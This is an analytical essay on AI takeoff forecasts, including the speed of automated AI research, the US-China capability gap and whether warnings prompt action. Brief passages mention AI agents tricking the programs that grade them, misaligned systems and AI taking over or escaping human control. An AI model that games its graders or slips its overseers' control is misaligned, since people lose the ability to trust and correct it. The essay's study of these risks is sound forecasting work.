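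The comparison works well for the inspections but is weaker for another of the plan's rules, under which either the US or China would eventually be able to halt any chip in a licensed data centre at any time. No government can remotely switch off another country's pharmacies. If hospitals, banks and armies everywhere came to depend on AI, this rule would give two governments great power over the rest of the world. Alexander describes the other countries as observers without a real vote, though they would get access to the AI and a share of the wealth.

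Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) expresses a broader worry about power, though it doesn't discuss Plan A. It expresses distrust of measures that give more control to a supposedly good AI, reduce competition among AI companies, or restrict advanced AI to a chosen few, and favors narrow rules against measurable risks. Plan A does well on competition and access, since it would let dozens of companies catch up and sell their systems worldwide. But it also broadly limits what AI may do and ends by giving AI control over nuclear weapons.

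Proponents of an agreement reply that power would be far more concentrated without one. Even if a company aligned its AI, one person or a handful of people might control the world's only superintelligent systems for some months. Two governments that can stop each other look fairly safe by comparison.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that governments would leave private companies in charge. If American leaders believed that superintelligence was near and extremely dangerous, they could use emergency powers to take over the laboratories, and voters who disliked the AI companies might support the move. The deal would then be between two governments that each owned their country's AI, instead of among dozens of competing companies. Plan A would lose much of its protection against concentrated power.

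## Whether a decade of warning is likely

A decade of warning requires the point of no return to come at least ten years after governments, companies and the public recognise that transformative AI is coming. That means after 2033 if they recognised it in 2023, or after 2036 if they recognised it in 2026.

The date of recognition is debatable. In 2023, British officials began writing scenarios for AI in 2030, with help from more than 70 experts. In *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the Government Office for Science says AI will clearly have a profound impact by 2030 and warns of "serious, potentially even existential harms" if governments don't intervene. Most leading AI companies now talk this way too. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed, according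 to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. People can oppose a slowdown and still think AI is transformative.

Ordinary businesses have noticed much less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. So 2026 is a reasonable date for recognition by the AI companies and some officials, but if recognition has to include most businesses and most of the public, it may not have happened yet.

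The end of the window depends on when AI takes over AI research and how fast things move afterwards. If recognition dates from 2026, a decade of warning means the point of no return comes no earlier than 2036. That is eight years after AI research is automated if automation happens in 2028, but only two if it happens in 2034.

### Davidson's model of the takeoff

Davidson's model measures takeoff from AI that can do 20% of economic tasks to AI that can do all of them, and treats it as a distance covered at some speed. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* measure both in *effective compute*, the computing power used to train a system multiplied by the quality of its algorithms. The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train the second AI than the first.

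The distance may be short because fairly small differences in brain size seem to go with large differences in intelligence, and because automating just a fifth of somebody's job is hard in practice. It may be long because the economy contains a huge variety of tasks and AI suits some far better than others. As for speed, effective compute in the largest training runs had grown about tenfold a year over the previous decade, mostly through higher spending and better algorithms. Davidson expected spending to grow more slowly during takeoff, but thought AI would speed up research enough to more than make up for this.

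| Case | Extra effective compute needed | Growth per year | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10-fold | 100-fold | about 6 months |
| Median | about 3,000-fold | about 20-fold | about 3 years |
| Conservative | 100-million-fold | about 3-fold | about 16 years |

At the median speed, a ten-year takeoff would require a ten-trillion-fold gap, far more than even the conservative case allows. At the conservative speed, a 100,000-fold gap would be enough. Slow progress could therefore produce a decade-long takeoff much more easily than a hard problem alone could. In 2023 Davidson put the chance of a takeoff longer than ten years at about 20%, though he said his probabilities were not robust.

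Economic statistics would give little warning. Ten years before full automation, world output in the model's median run has a doubling time of about 21 years, much as it does now. The doubling time falls to 8.4 years five years before full automation, and to about eight months one year before.

These figures describe what AI can do. Davidson thought that if AI was aligned, companies would need about ten years to go from using it in 20% of economic tasks to using it in nearly all of them, because workers resist and people are wary of letting machines make decisions. Slow adoption gives extra warning only if it delays the point of no return. It would do so if people lost control by coming to depend on AI, as in the invented history, but not if they lost control to a system inside a laboratory, which could happen when most offices had barely started using AI.

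### Feedback from software alone

Davidson's later work considers what happens if the number of chips stays fixed and only the software improves. Better algorithms let the same chips do more research, which leads to further improvements. But researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each new one takes more work. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, whether growth explodes depends on which effect is stronger.

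Suppose AI does all the research, and every doubling of software efficiency doubles the amount of research it can do. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, doublings might take 12, 9 and 7 months, and any number of them would fit into four years. If each takes three times as much research, they take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows. Which happens depends on the *return to research*, the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. Doublings get shorter if the return is above 1 and longer if it is below 1.

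AI doesn't yet do all the research, so Cunningham and colleagues also had to estimate how much improvements in AI add to research effort. They ask whether progress would show *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning that it would keep speeding up even if companies added no people or chips. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score.

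On their figures, algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so the return to research is about 1. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds roughly 4.5 points to the ECI. For the process to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

The best comparison Cunningham and colleagues could find was between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In early 2025 it wasn't clear that AI made engineers any faster, but Anthropic's engineers later reported that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, and the researchers think the engineers exaggerated. They conclude that the acceleration is not yet self-sustaining, but that the gain per point has been rising.

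This result is sensitive to its inputs. In one estimate Cunningham and colleagues list, algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. The return to research would then be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, so the same 9% would be enough. Other evidence points to a higher threshold than theirs. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months, which suggests that research effort is growing faster than they assumed. If so, each unit of effort achieves less than they thought.

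Two of the authors work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems. Their note for METR (2026) lists several ways the acceleration could fizzle out, but they don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What could slow it down

A lack of chips for experiments is one possible obstacle to rapid AI progress. About 90% of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If AI produced a thousand times as many ideas but the company had no more chips to test them on, most couldn't be tested right away. Some improvements to algorithms also work only in very large systems, so they do little for a company that can't train one.

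AI may also speed up only part of the work, as in alignment research. Suppose training involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process becomes free, training costs only halve, so efficiency can at most double. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest. Many researchers think today's agents pick only the low-hanging fruit, meaning the easiest improvements. In that case, companies could make quick gains at first and then return to the old pace.

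Physical production sets another limit. The world's stock of AI chips has doubled every seven months since 2022. If that continued for ten years, the stock would grow about 145,000-fold, which is hard to imagine unless AI made the economy grow at an extraordinary rate. New chip factories take years to build, and data centres need power and local consent. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in America. These limits are probably the best argument for a long takeoff. If the growth in computing power slows before AI can keep research accelerating by itself, progress may slow for a long time. But if AI reaches that point first, the shortage of chips may come too late to prolong the takeoff.

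### The acceleration at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on whether a decade of warning is likely comes from METR's eleven-week investigation of Anthropic, published in November 2026. Scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. Anthropic's researchers still mostly used AI as an assistant, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

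If progress stayed at twice its old speed, what used to take ten years would take five. If the speed doubled again each year, it would take two and a half.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives good reasons for caution. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress within 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the investigation and had little confidence in that conclusion. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

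The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably have seen a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise steady progress. The unreleased models made the acceleration clear. This matters for a warning period because the public may learn of an acceleration months after it has begun.

Employees' estimates were far higher. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Taken literally, that doubling would pass the 15% test if the two models were at most about five ECI points apart. METR considered the answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and speeding up employees doesn't speed up the whole company as much.

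### Time horizons and work outside the tests

METR's *50% time horizon* is the length of task that an AI system should complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Among more recent models, it has doubled about every four months.

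In February 2026 the best horizon was about 12 hours. Reaching 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, would take a little over seven doublings. AI would get there in mid-2028 if the horizon doubled every four months, and in mid-2030 if it doubled every seven. On either trend, systems that do a year's work on their own would arrive well before 2036.

It is less clear how far to trust such an extrapolation. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% (METR, 2026). By August, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because the tasks were too short.

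A tenfold increase in the horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that took people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early growth in the horizon therefore took relatively little improvement in AI. But the horizon kept doubling after AI had passed this range, so this doesn't account for the recent growth.

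In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The title of the new study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), gives its main conclusion. AI was still weaker on tasks where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If research depends heavily on choosing the right question, this weakness could considerably slow the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research.

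In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that the gap between AI's performance on tests and on real work is wide and growing. He uses OpenAI data on tasks its own staff give to AI. The length of task that AI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario would predict. This evidence is valuable because nobody chose the tasks for being easy to grade. But it covers only a few months and includes hardly any data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration. Both findings could be right if AI is improving quickly at well-defined parts of research and slowly at the rest. Cunningham and colleagues consider that combination the most likely in the near term.

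### The forecasts and what they forecast

Forecasters who seem to disagree may be predicting different events. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) distinguishes two. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a company would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A Superhuman AI Researcher is a higher bar, met when a company would rather have its AI and no human researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI.

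| Forecaster | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, August 2025 | Effective compute grows three times as fast by 2029 | 20% |
| Superforecasters, August 2025 | The same | 8% |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median of mid-2028 |
| Jack Clark of Anthropic, May 2026 | AI that could build its own successor without people | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, July 2026 | Full automation of AI research and development | Median of the end of 2028 |

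The 8% given by superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, now looks low. If the ECI rises steadily with each doubling of effective compute, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, METR's finding implies that effective compute at Anthropic was already growing almost twice as fast by October 2026.

Kokotajlo's forecasts rest partly on guesses that nobody can check yet. His median for the Automated Coder had been late 2029. He moved it partly because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, which led him to cut the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. With the horizon doubling every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which horizon would be enough, or whether any would. They now prefer to extrapolate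 how much AI speeds up programmers. If the extra speed doubles at regular intervals, a programmer who works 1.5 times as fast with AI will later work 2, 3 and then 5 times as fast.

METR's report on Anthropic then changed their forecast again. In August Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, all the authors expect one in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They calculate that AI's speedup of research is already five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Earlier in the year, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, had found that progress was at only about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

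Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano, who argued for a slow takeoff in 2018, has also changed his mind. Christiano now expects very rapid progress and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Zvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also worries that some people are overreacting.

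Several of these people reacted to the same report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it separately. They have also moved their dates by a year or more within months, and could move them back. Still, even if their dates are five years too early, the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive in about 2032. A decade of warning from 2026 would then require at least four more years between that arrival and the point of no return.

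### How a decade could still happen

The Government Office for Science treats a wide range of scenarios as plausible but doesn't say how likely they are. In two of its five scenarios, progress slows and AI outperforms people at only a minority of mental tasks by 2030. In another two, progress continues and AI matches most people at most mental tasks. In the last, AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental tasks, misaligned systems pose severe risks, and companies neglect safety as they race. The slower scenarios leave room for a decade of warning from 2026, but that much warning would be very unlikely in the fastest.

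In the "Plateau" scenario from *The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, AI progress slows because developers run out of good data, AI agents learn to trick the programs that grade them, and investors lose interest. The scenario has progress levelling off by late 2026, which hasn't happened. Shortages of data or money could still slow progress later, but a slowdown in 2030 would begin with far more capable systems than one in 2026, and those systems would be closer to being dangerous.

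Governments could also create a decade of warning by agreement. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports the *AI 2040* team's estimate of a 5 to 20% chance of Plan A or something like it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that progress is slow enough by itself, and a 10% chance of an agreement if it isn't. If half of such agreements last ten years, the total chance of a decade is 14.5%. Somebody who trusts Naam's data more than METR's might put the chance of slow progress at 30%, which raises the total to 33.5%. A decade of warning is unlikely on either assumption, but too likely to ignore, especially for people whose work would achieve much more in that case.

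## Whether the major powers would stay matched

The speed of an AI takeoff affects whether the major powers stay matched, as well as how long they have to respond. A country that is six months behind has only slightly weaker AI if progress is slow, but if progress is very fast, the same delay could be the difference between a useful research assistant and a system that outclasses every human scientist.

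Suppose a follower trails the leader by L months, and some measure of AI capability doubles every D months. The leader is then ahead by a factor of 2^(L/D). With a six-month lag, the factor is about 1.2 if capability doubles every two years, 2 if it doubles every six months, and 64 if it doubles every month.

The formula applies only if both sides follow the same path and the lag stays fixed. It also doesn't show how much power a lead would bring. A 64-fold lead on some measure of capability might give a country a modest advantage in many fields, or one weapon that nobody can defend against.

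Applying the formula today requires choosing a quantity that doubles, such as effective compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. If each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate for better algorithms, effective compute doubles about every four months. A six-month lag then means a nearly threefold gap in effective compute.

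A faster takeoff widens the lead only if the doubling time shrinks proportionally more than the lag. If both fall by 90%, the leader stays ahead by the same factor.

### Kokotajlo's argument for a decisive lead

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that one project might come to dominate even if AI develops gradually. If the future is like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, as Christiano had said it would be, Kokotajlo gave at least a 30% chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

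Kokotajlo began with Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. A player rated 400 points above another wins about 90% of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than Poland, and also about 400 points stronger than the world of 1910. Iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He concluded that several times in the past 300 years, one state could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier.

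If progress is 10 times faster, a three-year lead might do what a thirty-year lead would have done at the earlier pace. If it is 100 times faster, a lead of about four months might be enough. A six-month lead would be equal to five years at 10 times the earlier pace, thirty years at 60 times, and fifty years at 100 times.

No country got thirty years ahead during the Industrial Revolution. Britain tried to keep its new technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out plans and expertise. Kokotajlo thought an AI project could keep its secrets more easily than an entire economy could, and would need to keep them for only a few years. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union built its first bomb four years after the Americans.

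In Kokotajlo's model, every project can use all public ideas plus its own secret ones, so the project with the most secrets is ahead, even if it invents less than the rest of the world combined. He noted that DeepMind's parent company was covering losses of around a billion dollars a year, which suggested that a project could survive for years without selling its discoveries.

Critics doubted that this would work in a booming economy. Rivals that sold their AI could spend the proceeds on more computing power, and the secretive project's backers would soon be poor by comparison. But a company can sell the use of a system without revealing how it works, as search engines do. A government could also fund a secret project by taxing the boom. Christiano accepted that a major state might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but not that a company could. Kokotajlo replied in his *Review of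 Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that a company might gain control of the American government through AI-assisted lobbying and activism, rather than by fighting it.

Other projects could also unite against the leader. Kokotajlo thought this would be difficult because AI research depends on a few gifted people talking face to face. He also thought a successful coalition could itself dominate everyone else. His answer is weaker if progress depends mainly on chips and electricity, since countries that control the supply can hold back a rival without sharing any ideas.

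### The mistake in the argument

Kokotajlo later realized that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. A hundred secret ideas give a one-year lead if rivals discover a hundred ideas a year, but only about five weeks if they discover a thousand a year.

Kokotajlo compared two projects to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Similarly, if every project keeps all its discoveries secret, faster progress increases the leader's advantage. If most discoveries are public, the lag shrinks. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

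That reverses much, but not all, of the original argument. A reader asked whether domination might depend on the number of secret ideas rather than the months they save, and Kokotajlo agreed that it might. He still thought a decisive lead was probably more likely now than in earlier periods of rapid change, because leaks and spying would not speed up as much as AI. He guessed that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a multi-year takeoff could probably dominate.

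The argument now depends on what share of progress the leader makes by itself, and automated research could raise that share considerably. If a company's AI systems do most of its research and it publishes none of the results, its competitors no longer benefit from most of what it learns.

### How large the gap is now

Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has come from the United States. Epoch finds that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Other measurements compare closed models with *open-weight* ones, which anyone can download, run and modify. The best open-weight models now come mostly from China, so this comparison is a rough guide to the gap between the countries.

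The American government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluated two Chinese models, first DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI (2026)) and later GLM-5.2 (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute tested both on hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a later estimate for hacking.

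| Measurement | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open models on the general index | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 overall | About 6 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Open models, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open models, hacking only | 6 to 7 months |

These results are closer than they seem. To allow for statistical error, Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it does better in at least 5% of random resamplings of the test scores. If catching up instead requires a higher score, the lag rises from four months to six. The average gap was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

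The choice of tests matters more. On the tests that DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, some of which were not public, it was about as good as GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% in one mathematics contest, but on a test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI's overall ratings imply that GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of tasks that V4 Pro solved half the time.

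*How far behind are open models?* also finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which is a good reason to distrust reports of near parity based on percentages. The Stanford AI Index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). In October, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported a similar figure from Bloomberg Intelligence for the LiveBench test. But by late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on another index, 28% lower than the best public American model's 65. A small percentage difference may mean that the models are equally good, or only that the test is too easy to separate them.

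Rankings also change quickly. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that America's supposed lead of 6 to 12 months might have collapsed. The model ranked third in the world that month but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it was significantly worse at hacking than the newest leading models.

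UK AISI cautions against generalizing from its hacking results to other abilities. It measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in 2025, so the gap in hacking had narrowed by July. Epoch's October figure is at the upper end of the July range, but Epoch used different tests, so the two results don't show whether the gap has widened again.

### What the tests leave out

A country can nearly match its rival on tests while having far less computing power. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.5 scored about the same in January 2026 as Grok 4, an American model released six months earlier. Epoch's estimates imply that training Grok 4 took more than 80 times as much computing power as training Kimi K2.5, though Epoch calls its Grok 4 figure speculative. Followers can evidently reach an old level of performance with much less computing power than the leader used.

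Computing power would matter more once AI did most of the research. If two countries had equally good models but one had ten times as many chips, that country could run about ten times as many AI researchers. It would not necessarily make ten times as much progress, but a small gap between the two countries' models in test scores would be poor evidence that the countries would stay close.

A good model also does not by itself give a country a military advantage. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认"双线失守"* (2026) translates a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that puts China 3 to 12 months behind. The report describes Chinese models as good enough to help with intelligence analysis and operational planning, but energy use and slow responses have held back their military use. An army with a slightly weaker model could therefore be ahead in practice if it had found ways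 to use that model.

Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans often confuse the gap in capability with other supposed Chinese advantages. Amodei has written that the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down, but when Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. The US could therefore behave as if it had been overtaken while its models were still months ahead, and it would face the same pressure to cut corners as if the two countries were really tied.

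### What could close or widen the gap

Followers can learn from the leader's products through *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The Korea Times reports that in September 2026 three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of aggressively distilling American models. Several Chinese companies deny that their progress comes from distillation. A developer can copy only the abilities that appear in the stronger model's answers, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at hacking.

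Open models help more countries keep up because they make one developer's work available to everyone. But neither open models nor distillation would help much if the leader kept its best systems for its own research. Epoch AI notes that the leading closed developers don't always release their most capable models, so the real gap may already be larger than measured. Spies could steal an unreleased system, but their government would still need enough chips to run it and people who could improve it.

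American export controls try to limit China's supply of chips by barring it from buying the most advanced ones and the machines that make them. In autumn 2026, the US tightened its rules for Asian data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Z.ai has reportedly delayed its releases for lack of chips. The article estimates that stronger defences against distillation could widen the gap between American and Chinese models, now three to six months, to nine months.

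At today's doubling time of about four months, increasing the lag from six months to nine would raise the leader's advantage from roughly 3 times to 5 times. If capability doubled every month, the same change would raise the advantage from 64 times to 512 times. Export controls that make little difference now could be decisive if they were still working when progress became very fast.

They may not last that long. The German broadcaster DW reports that Chinese companies have responded to the controls by building many open models on "good enough" technology. DeepSeek is also adapting its software to chips made by the Chinese company Huawei. Robert Lea, the Bloomberg Intelligence analyst behind the LiveBench comparison, thinks China's success with domestic hardware casts doubt on America's long-term lead. The controls may slow China for several years while giving it a strong reason to build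 a chip industry that America can't cut off. In a takeoff that lasts a decade or more, that industry would have time to grow.

### Who would lead later

In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), William MacAskill and Mia Taylor judge that the US and China would be about equally likely to lead if full automation of AI research came by 2045, since China might make its own advanced chips by then. They also expect a late takeoff to depend more on producing chips in large numbers, and think China may be better at expanding industry quickly.

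Countries can be equally likely to lead without being evenly matched, just as two runners can have equal chances before a race that one of them wins by a wide margin. The two authors also estimated how likely a country is to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The columns for no decisive advantage are derived from their figures by subtraction.

| Full automation by the end of | US gains it (Taylor) | China gains it (Taylor) | Neither gains it (Taylor) | No country gains it (MacAskill) |
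|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 85% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| 2035 | 55% | 30% | 15% | 25% |
| 2045 | 35% | 50% | 15% | 40% |

Even with almost twenty years before full automation, both think somebody will probably be able to dominate. They admit that they might have reached different conclusions if they had made their guesses on another day. Their dates also don't determine how fast the takeoff would be, although they expect a later one to be slower. Someone who was sure that the takeoff would last a decade should probably assign parity a higher probability than the one in the table.

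An agreement such as Plan A could also keep the two powers matched, but only for as long as they could enforce it.

### Whether other states would count

Since 2023, no model from outside the US and China has led Epoch's index. The Stanford AI Index counts 50 models from the US and 30 from China, Caixin Global reports. Other governments can download open models that are only months behind the best, but they need chips to run them and depend on foreign developers to keep publishing new ones. If those developers stopped, a country that had only used other people's models would fall behind quickly.

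Some countries have power that doesn't depend on leading in AI. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the Netherlands makes the machines that print them. Either could disrupt a larger country's AI programme, though doing so against American wishes would be hard. Russia, Britain and France have nuclear weapons, which would deter an attack even if their AI were mediocre, as long as nobody else's AI could find and disable the weapons first.

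To match the US and China, a third country would need its own chips and researchers, or allies willing to share theirs. Companies could reach that level more easily than another country could. In September 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI all ranked above the Chinese model Kimi K3. If China fell behind, these companies might still limit one another's power, unless the American government took control of them.

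## Whether recognised warnings change what governments and companies do

A decade of warning helps only if people use it. In the invented history, investigators find the cause of the port-scheduling failure, but their finding might lead to a new law, a quick repair or nothing. To respond well, people have to notice a warning, agree on its cause, and accept the burden of acting even if their rivals don't share it. If they had a 70% chance of completing each step after completing the one before, they would complete all three only about a third of the time.

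### Smoke without an alarm

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough.

Yudkowsky builds on this experiment in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017). He argues that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door, since most alarms are false. People still leave the building because they know everyone else has heard the alarm, so nobody will think them foolish. He believes no event will make people feel similarly free to act on AGI, and that those who wait for a clear sign before they start work will wait too long.

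Even the people closest to a breakthrough may not see it coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he was running one. Any success in AI may also only mean that the task was easier than people thought. Some had expected a computer to need something close to general intelligence to become world chess champion, but Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 with techniques that did not carry over easily to other problems.

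Yudkowsky also thinks many confident predictions of slow progress are not based on a real model. At a conference, he asked a panel of well-known researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. Most of them had just agreed that AGI was far away, but after a silence, only two answered. One said AI would not reach 80% on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, on which a recent result was 50 to 60%. Within months, researchers reported about 70%.

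A reader of the essay compared this kind of uncertainty to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a one. The expected wait is twenty rolls at the start and still twenty just before the one comes up. So someone who keeps giving the same estimate until the last moment may not be making a mistake.

Yudkowsky thought people might begin to say openly that AGI was ten years away, but only very shortly before it arrived. The leading AI companies now make such statements regularly. Whether that counts against his prediction depends on how much time is left. If the point of no return comes in 2040, people spoke up much earlier than he expected, but if it comes in 2028, he was about right.

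Katja Grace (2021) of AI Impacts replied in *Beyond fire alarms* that alarms hardly work this way even for fires. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was also ringing. In another filmed test, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, and left quickly once a person in a vest told them to go.

Grace thinks people usually escape danger more gradually. One person asks whether anybody else can smell something, another goes to look, and concern grows with the evidence. Fear of embarrassment slows this but doesn't stop it. Her example is genetic engineering in the 1970s, when a few scientists worried about some experiments and other people opposed these scientists throughout, but the field still held a conference on the risks.

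She also points out that people build fire alarms and write the rules that go with them. An official can require everyone to leave a dormitory when the bell rings without looking frightened, because there is no fire when the official makes the rule. It also helps if people have another reason to go outside, such as a frail mother who insists on leaving or free beer on the lawn. The equivalent for AI might be a rule, agreed years ahead, that a company must stop training if a system gets a certain result on a test.

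A reader commenting on *Beyond fire alarms* accepted that alarms are rare but considered this bad news. Setting up a way to make a danger common knowledge takes money and effort, so people won't have one for a risk in which nobody has invested. Grace and this reader disagree mainly about how well people manage without alarms.

Noticing may also get harder as AI improves faster. *Warning shots*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares this to watching a racing car. Someone beside the track sees a blur whether the car is doing 150 miles an hour, which is fairly common, or 400, which is remarkable. Large advances in AI now come from month to month, but a person who only glances at the headlines may notice only steady progress.

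### How often people sleepwalk into disaster

Pessimists may underestimate how strongly people react once they see a danger. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), Stefan Schubert argues that forecasters too often expect people to walk into a disaster without trying to prevent it. Marx thought the ruling classes would fail to head off a revolution, and others predicted that the world would run out of resources or that computers would fail in the year 2000. In most of these cases, there might have been a catastrophe if people had not worked hard to avoid it.

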